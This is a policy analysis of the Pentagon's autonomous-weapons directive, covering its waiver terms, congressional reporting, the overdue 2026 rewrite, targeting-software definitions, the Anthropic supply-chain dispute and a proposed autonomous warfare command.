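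Horowitz does expect the review to be an obstacle for autonomous weapons that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. He told Schneider that the models were not ready for such weapons, and that it was "tough for me to imagine" one surviving the Pentagon's review. He was concerned about reliability and the difficulty of testing, not enemy deception in particular. He was also making a prediction. In April 2026 the Pentagon was not publicly known to have put any leading AI company's model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

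The most visible refusal so far came from a supplier in that dispute, the AI company Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow their use in fully autonomous weapons because it considered them too unreliable. Horowitz thinks the Pentagon wasn't trying to build such weapons with them anyway, so the refusal may not have stopped a weapon either.

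### A restraint or a road map?

The directive's critics and defenders both say that it prohibits no weapon, but they disagree about whether it should prohibit any.

Six days after Carter signed the original directive, Mark Gubrud (2012) argued in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that it gave a green light to semi-autonomous weapons of every kind. The Pentagon had written separate guidelines for autonomous weapons that attack people, and he took this as a sign that approval "would not be extraordinary". Until such an approval came, he expected officials to deny that any such program had one and to point to the policy when people asked about killer robots. Officials have answered questions about particular weapons by describing the policy, but his expectation about approvals proved less accurate, at least up to 2019.

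Klare similarly calls the 2023 version a road map because, he argues, designers who check off its requirements can expect to win approval. Mary Wareham, who helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense, "It's not a policy of self-restraint."

Human Rights Watch adds that outsiders can't tell who decides whether a weapon needs review, or how often they decide it doesn't. It also notes that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, and that it allows sales abroad, after which the United States no longer has exclusive control of a weapon. Exports are especially relevant to tampering because, if ten countries had the Army's munition, an enemy could try to buy or steal one from the least careful of them instead of waiting for one to land unexploded.

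Horowitz replies that every weapon should meet the requirements anyway, such as working as intended and being usable within the law. He argues that the burden isn't "undue" because a military service that wants an autonomous weapon just has to prove these things. Kahn sees the extra scrutiny as a way to adopt new technology quickly without neglecting safety. Both think the lack of a prohibition isn't a loophole, because nobody in the Pentagon meant to prohibit anything.

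Horowitz's strongest argument is that soldiers' lives depend on their weapons, so "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries". This is persuasive about failures that soldiers can see, such as a munition that keeps missing tanks. It's less persuasive about hacking, since a munition with an open update channel works perfectly until an enemy finds the channel. The programs that left known cyber flaws unfixed in the 2010s had the same incentive to make their weapons work.

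Horowitz and Allen both defend the directive, but Horowitz calls its review "a simple checklist" and Allen calls it "incredibly rigorous". Both can be right, because the list is short but each of the 11 requirements Allen counted in the 2012 version took considerable evidence to meet. For the version of the Army's weapon in which the munition picks the target, the requirement about realistic enemy action could alone mean months of test flights against jammers and decoys.

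Some lawmakers value the directive as a safeguard. Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth in a letter (Gallego, 2026) that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked how the Pentagon would address that risk if a new version shortened testing. He evidently believes that the current rules slow some things down and that the delay is worthwhile.

### When software picks the target

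The 2026 argument over definitions is about a gap that could make even strict senior review matter less. According to CSIS, the Pentagon still looks for autonomy in "the thing that flies", although software at a headquarters can choose the targets and assign a munition to each.

Suppose the Army connects its munition, whose targets an operator picks, to such software. Reconnaissance drones find 80 vehicles in an hour, and the software matches each to a munition. If a soldier must approve every match, an operator has formally selected every target and the munition remains semi-autonomous, but the soldier has only 45 seconds per match, including time to look at the picture. If the Army removes the soldier, nobody has selected the targets. The 2023 text defines an operator as "a person", so the munition and software together could hardly count as semi-autonomous.

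The current definition may therefore already cover the extreme case. But separate programs might build the munition and the software. The munition's managers could truthfully say that their weapon attacks only the targets it receives, and the software's managers could say that their product isn't a weapon. Neither group would have an obvious duty to bring the combination to senior review.

This would also leave a gap in protection against deception. Fooling one munition's camera wastes only that munition, but an enemy who feeds false reports to the software could misdirect all 80 at once, even with every munition working as designed. The department's general cybersecurity rules would still apply to the software, but the directive's requirements for AI that resists spoofing and for tests against an enemy who adapts might not.

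A CSIS paper calls for the new directive to define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The paper also urges the military to start experimenting with autonomy now, and its proposed definition isn't meant to slow these systems down.

The definition fits the problem fairly well, but CSIS then describes its scope as any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much wider. Software that sorts satellite pictures could qualify. Bajak reports that the Pentagon had more than 800 unclassified AI projects in 2023. If one in ten fell under the rule and each needed both approvals, the senior officials would face 160 decisions, and would either cause long delays or sign without reading much. A workable rule would probably have to keep the narrower wording and cover software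 only when it can send a target to a weapon with no person in between.

Tan is more cautious, arguing that the definitions need an update, not an overhaul. Horowitz shares some of CSIS's concern about software, but he told Schneider that he worries less about rogue drones than about senior commanders who trust a targeting dashboard too much. A new definition wouldn't help with that, because a person still makes the decision. Better training might help, and so might a limit on how many targets one person may approve in an hour.

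A June 2026 bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed (U.S. Senate, 2026) would extend review to "supporting artificial intelligence capabilities" and sort systems by how much human judgment they need. That would make it less important whether targeting software counts as a weapon. The HALO Act (GovInfo), from the same month, would instead write the definitions into law. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires that a "human operator" has "previously selected" the targets, which makes it harder to pass off software's choice as an operator's. But the definition keeps the word "intended", so the label would still depend partly on what a service says it plans to do.

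The White House memorandum gave the Pentagon until early September 2026 to respond. Late that month, the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo relayed a *Washington Post* report on UN talks about autonomous weapons and noted that the new directive was still not public.

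## Who can waive or rewrite the requirements?

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review, and either the deputy or the secretary can rewrite the whole directive by signing a new one. In both cases the Pentagon has to tell Congress within 30 days but doesn't need its consent. A waiver doesn't remove the duties to protect a weapon against tampering, hacking and deception, but a rewrite could. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but no new version appears to have been published by early December, three months after the deadline.

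### What a waiver removes

The 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive both allow waivers in an emergency, but the 2023 terms are looser.

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may ask | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and technology, "and" the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The under secretary for policy, for acquisition or for research, "or" the vice chairman |
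| Who decides | The deputy secretary | The deputy secretary |
| Grounds | "urgent military operational need" | "urgent military need" |
| What the waiver covers | The review guidelines, except the legal review | The review and its checklists, with no exception |
| Time limit | None | None |

The change from "and" to "or" could matter most. The 2012 sentence can be read as requiring all three officials to request a waiver together. They were also the reviewers, so a waiver would have needed the agreement of everyone whose review it replaced. Under the 2023 text, one official can request a waiver even if the others object. That official may be the under secretary for acquisition, whose job is to buy weapons. The text also doesn't rule out requesting a waiver after the reviewers have rejected a weapon.

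The 2023 waiver covers two parts of the directive: the paragraph that requires the approvals and the section that contains the reviewers' checklists. It does not cover the baseline requirements, which are in other parts. If, during a war, the Army wanted the version of its loitering munition that picks its own targets, the vice chairman could ask for a waiver and the deputy secretary could grant it. The Army would still have to meet all the baseline requirements, including anti-tamper mechanisms and tests against an enemy who adapts.

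The Army would lose the outside check on that work and a few requirements that appear only in the checklists. One requires the design to account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Another requires monitoring to cover changes in the weapon's data inputs and in how troops use it, while the general monitoring clauses mention only the weapon's design and its surroundings. Losing the data input requirement would be unfortunate because an enemy who feeds the munition false signals changes its data inputs, although a careful tester could treat those signals as part of the surroundings.

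The missing exception for legal review probably matters less than it seems, because a separate paragraph of the 2023 text, which the waiver doesn't reach, requires the services to have lawyers review every weapon they intend to buy or modify. That paragraph cites two other directives, which a waiver under this one can't suspend. But the Pentagon's general counsel, who coordinates legal reviews of weapons submitted to the senior officials, may no longer be involved. With a waiver, the Army might not submit the munition to those officials, and its own lawyers could do the review alone. They could also do it quickly. For counter-drone weapons, the September 2026 memo already calls for legal reviews generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to the press release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer.

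A waiver of the two approvals also increases the pressure to shorten testing. If the approvals took six months each and the Army's own tests took eight months, all one after another, a waiver would cut the wait from 20 months to 8, and only the tests would be left to shorten. That wouldn't require another waiver, because the directive asks for "sufficient confidence" and "appropriate" protection, and an official in a hurry can decide that less testing meets those standards.

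It is unclear what the directive requires when the Army later changes a weapon that entered service under a waiver. Under the 2023 text, a weapon needs no review if an earlier approval covers it, but a waiver isn't an approval. On the most natural reading, a new version of the munition with a retrained recognition model would need the full review or another waiver, unless the first waiver was broad enough to cover it. Nothing in the directive prevents the deputy secretary from issuing a waiver that broad.

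Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the "significant loopholes" carried over from the 2012 directive. A reasonable argument for having it is that, without a legal way to skip the review in an emergency, a service would be tempted to call its weapon semi-autonomous, and outsiders would be less likely to find out. A waiver at least needs a senior official's signature and now has to be reported.

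### What Congress learns

Three laws require the Pentagon to report to the defense committees about the directive. The Congressional Research Service describes all three, and AGORA reproduces the one on waivers.

| What happens | What the Pentagon must send | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody changes the directive | A description of the change and the reasons for it | Within 30 days |
| Somebody grants a waiver | The reasons, the weapon or technology covered, and how long the waiver should last | Within 30 days |
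| Weapons are approved or deployed | A report on approvals, refusals, waivers and legal reviews | Every year until the end of 2029 |

The duty to report waivers dates from the 2026 defense authorization act. Congress put it in the permanent US Code, with no end date, and applied it to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon can't avoid it by reissuing the policy. The law also improves on the directive by requiring a written statement of how long a waiver should last. The phrase "weapon system or technology" suggests that Congress thought a single waiver might cover more than one weapon.

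However, these reports all come after the decision, so the Army could launch every munition covered by a waiver before the committees heard of the waiver. The notice also doesn't have to list which protections are unfinished. If the deputy secretary waived review of a munition whose update channel had failed a cyber test, the Pentagon could explain the urgent need and describe the weapon accurately without mentioning the test, and committee members could ask about the test only if they already knew of it.

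None of the three laws covers exemptions. When a program decides that its munition is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, it keeps a written record, but nobody has to send that record to Congress. A service that wants to avoid attention therefore has a reason to interpret the definitions generously rather than seek a waiver.

### Why is the update late?

The 90-day deadline in the White House memorandum NSPM-11 fell on 3 September. The Pentagon has said little about it. In June, when NOTUS asked about the update, a Defense Department official described the existing policy. Senator Gallego had not yet received a reply to his letter to Hegseth. No official appears to have publicly explained why the deadline passed.

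The delay may just be ordinary bureaucracy. The Department of War's rulebook for directives allows 160 working days to reissue one, not counting the time to write the draft. The 90-day deadline allowed about 62. Even a change to less than a quarter of the text normally takes 98 working days, and a temporary memo that can stand in for a directive for up to two years takes 91. If the standard process for a full reissue had begun the Monday after the president signed, it would have ended in late January 2027. The rulebook gives priority to presidential orders and lets offices agree on a faster schedule, so the Pentagon could have met the deadline. But missing it is weak evidence that officials are fighting over the content.

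Under the same rulebook, directives of this kind can have at most 12 pages and should contain no procedures. The 2023 text has 24 pages, including a flow chart, a section on testing and two checklists. The office that manages directives can grant exceptions, so all of this may stay. If it doesn't grant one, the drafters would have to cut the detail or move it into an instruction, a type of document that can be longer and that an under secretary can sign.

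If the checklists were moved to a separate instruction, one under secretary could change the requirement to show that a weapon resists jamming and decoys, and wouldn't need the signature of the secretary or deputy secretary. The law on reporting changes, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, covers changes to Directive 3000.09, so the Pentagon could argue that it doesn't cover a separate instruction.

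The rulebook also lets Hegseth set policy more quickly by issuing a memo outside the normal process. These memos appear on the department's website only if officials clear them for release. He could use one to give reviewers a 30-day deadline, as the counter-drone memo did for a different set of approvals. The Pentagon would presumably have to notify Congress if a memo plainly altered the directive, but it's debatable whether notice would be required if the memo only told officials how to apply the directive.

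The department's new targeting doctrine isn't public either. The latest public edition dates from 2018, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The directive has always been public, and a classified replacement would be harder to hide, because the department's public website lists even classified directives by number.

### What the president asked for

NSPM-11 requires the new directive to respect the chain of command, keep up with AI and fit the memorandum's general policy, which is to speed up the military's use of AI while keeping it "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Beyond that, it doesn't specify what the directive should contain. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the update could "radically" change the American approach to AI in war. EPIC, a civil-liberties group, criticized the memorandum in *White House Publishes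 National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) for paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Neither had a draft of the directive to work from.

The memorandum's definitions are more informative about protection against interference than its slogans are. It defines robustness as the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including conditions the system was not meant for. This is broader than the 2023 test clause, which has testers check that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". If the Army designed its munition for open desert, the new definition would give a tester grounds to fly it over a village too.

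But the definition doesn't mention an enemy. The 2023 text requires AI that is resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". If a new directive replaced those words with the memorandum's, it would lose the clearest statement that somebody will try to fool the weapon. The definition also sets no minimum standard, so a munition that recognized 90% of tanks in the desert and 40% near a village would still be maintaining "a level of performance". Ideally, the drafters would keep the 2023 clause and add the memorandum's point about unfamiliar conditions.

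**Controllability** is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when necessary. If this applies to each munition, the Army could not let one pick its own targets after jamming cuts its link. The Army could reply that it controls the munitions as a group by launching a few at a time. Unless the new directive specifies which reading applies, this word could either block such weapons or have no effect on them.

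The memorandum also requires the Pentagon to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. As a rule about adversaries, this is stricter than anything in the directive, which requires only "appropriate" protection. No weapon could comply with it literally, because an enemy with a strong enough jammer or a good enough decoy can degrade almost anything. The memorandum presumably targets narrower threats, such as a hidden way to switch a model off. It suggests using "contractual clauses or other means", but a contract would not stop an enemy.

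The memorandum requires an annual review of the directive. The rulebook already tells offices to review each of their directives every year and check that it fits "the policies of the current administration", so this requirement is less of a change than it appears. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months. That is a good reason for frequent updates, and the Pentagon's standard timetable for reissuing a directive is longer than six months. But if officials rewrote the whole text every year, a program that takes five years could face several sets of rules before it fielded anything. It would be easier to keep the principles stable and update the testing guidance.

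Some of that guidance should come under NSPM-11, which gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security and a strategy setting baseline practices for AI security. It also calls for a plan that includes a test range for military and intelligence AI, if Congress provides the money. Good standard methods could improve the munition's resistance to decoys more than a new directive would, because the 2023 text already requires the tests but leaves most of the details to others. The memorandum calls for publishing the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them.

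### Can a supplier set the limits?

The demand about commercial entities came during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company had barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons because it considered the models too unreliable, which in effect added a requirement that the deputy secretary could not waive.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and on 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

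The security argument has some force. If a company can change a model after delivery, an enemy could tamper with the weapon by hacking the company or bribing one of its engineers. But that danger has little to do with the supplier's opinions. A company willing to have its model used in autonomous weapons would be just as open to hacking if it kept the same access.

The better protection is technical. If the Army stores its own copy of the recognition model in each munition and installs only updates it has tested and signed, the supplier can't switch anything off in the middle of a war. But the Army then has to find and fix more flaws itself, or wait for a supplier that may no longer be willing to help. NSPM-11 makes the relationship with suppliers more fragile by ordering agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agencies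 can make exceptions for up to a year, including for testing.

The ruling on supply-chain risk did not settle whether Anthropic was right about reliability. Under the directive, a program to let a large language model choose targets would still have to provide "sufficient confidence" that the model worked against an enemy who adapts.

### Do the AI ethics principles still apply?

The requirements apply to weapons as long as the 2023 directive is in force. The directive cites two earlier documents on AI, the ethical principles that the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020 and the department's later strategy for responsible AI. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, along with "associated guidance". The principles and the strategy both predate Biden's memorandum, so NSPM-11 doesn't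 seem to rescind them.

The directive prints all five principles in full, so they would still bind weapons programs if the department dropped the 2020 memo. The directive only refers to the strategy, however, and relies on it to define the key term "robust AI". If the department withdrew the strategy, the Army would still have to make its munition resilient against adversarial attacks and spoofing, but the definition of "robust AI" would be in a canceled document.

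In January 2026, Hegseth told the department to become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", and a new directive could easily omit or rename principles adopted under earlier leaders. However, the revised targeting doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", although it doesn't supply them.

### Would Congress write the rules into law?

The directive is a weak guarantee because one official can rewrite it, and some senators want to put parts of it into law. NOTUS reported in June that the Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill would include some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would have to test these weapons against adaptive enemies, report incidents involving them to Congress, and share details of its AI safety testing.

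Putting the "adaptive adversaries" test into law would make it harder to waive or remove. The deputy secretary can waive a directive's requirements, but can waive a statute's only if the statute allows it. A new secretary couldn't remove the test by signing a shorter directive, and the test office would have a legal reason to ask for staff and jammers after its cuts. But the bill copies the directive's flexible wording, so the law still wouldn't define how well a weapon must perform to pass. The bill also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks, and NOTUS points out that it doesn't explain what that judgment would look like.

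The duty to report incidents may be the more useful part, because Congress would start to receive reports of autonomous weapons failing. Some of the most important cases might still be missing, because a successful deception can look exactly like a breakdown. If an enemy spoofed the munition's navigation and made it crash in a field, the Army might record the cause as a faulty receiver.

Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about a new directive. He saw more value in a law that puts people at the center of decisions to use force. Such a law would protect that principle but would do little about hacking, because a person can approve every target in good faith while looking at a picture that an enemy has altered.

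The bill had not become law by October, when the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described it as the Senate committee's text. Section 917, which was only in the Senate's bill, would create a military command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests.

### What the new command could change

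Hegseth wants a similar command, and his staff have planned for what to do if Congress doesn't act. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November. The Pentagon is to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, and the deadline for sending the president a proposed commander's name is 7 January 2027. The command is to begin operating on 1 October 2027. Under the memo, if legislation doesn't come, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

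Under the 2023 directive, the new commander would have no say in approvals. Combatant commanders must use weapons in the way the reviewers approved, and they are not among the officials who can ask for a waiver. To change that, Hegseth would have to alter the directive or issue a memo that overrides it. The announced plans don't mention either.

But he wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and this exposes a gap in the text. The directive assigns its most specific security duties, including robust AI and cyber survivability, to the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command, the defense agencies and the department's field activities, but not to other combatant commands. If the new command developed its own munition, the directive's general policy on testing, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity would apply, because that policy covers the whole department.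 But the command could argue that the more specific duties did not. Adding the command to the list would fix this, and the overdue update is the obvious place to do it.

Section 917 raises a different problem, because a command whose mission is to field uncrewed weapons quickly would also run the operational tests that show whether they are ready. This wouldn't be new, since the services already test weapons they want to buy, and a command that will fight with the weapons has a strong interest in finding their faults. But the Pentagon's operational test office, which usually provides the check on such tests, has shrunk.

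For now, the more influential body may be a small Pentagon office that Hegseth created by memo in the summer. Its head is the "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). The National Law Review expects the office to recommend where autonomy funding should go and to try out a new buying process that emphasizes "rapid testing and fielding". The office can't approve an autonomous weapon under the directive either, but the officials who can will review programs it has promoted to the Pentagon's leaders.

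On 1 October 2026 the acting secretary of the Army, Adam Telle, ordered it to speed up work on several kinds of autonomous equipment, including "autonomous fires" and combat vehicles, so that it can field them by fiscal 2028. The Army may be using "autonomous" loosely, for weapons that steer themselves toward targets a soldier has picked. If any of the new weapons are meant to choose their own targets in an attack, they will need both senior approvals, or a waiver, by September 2028.
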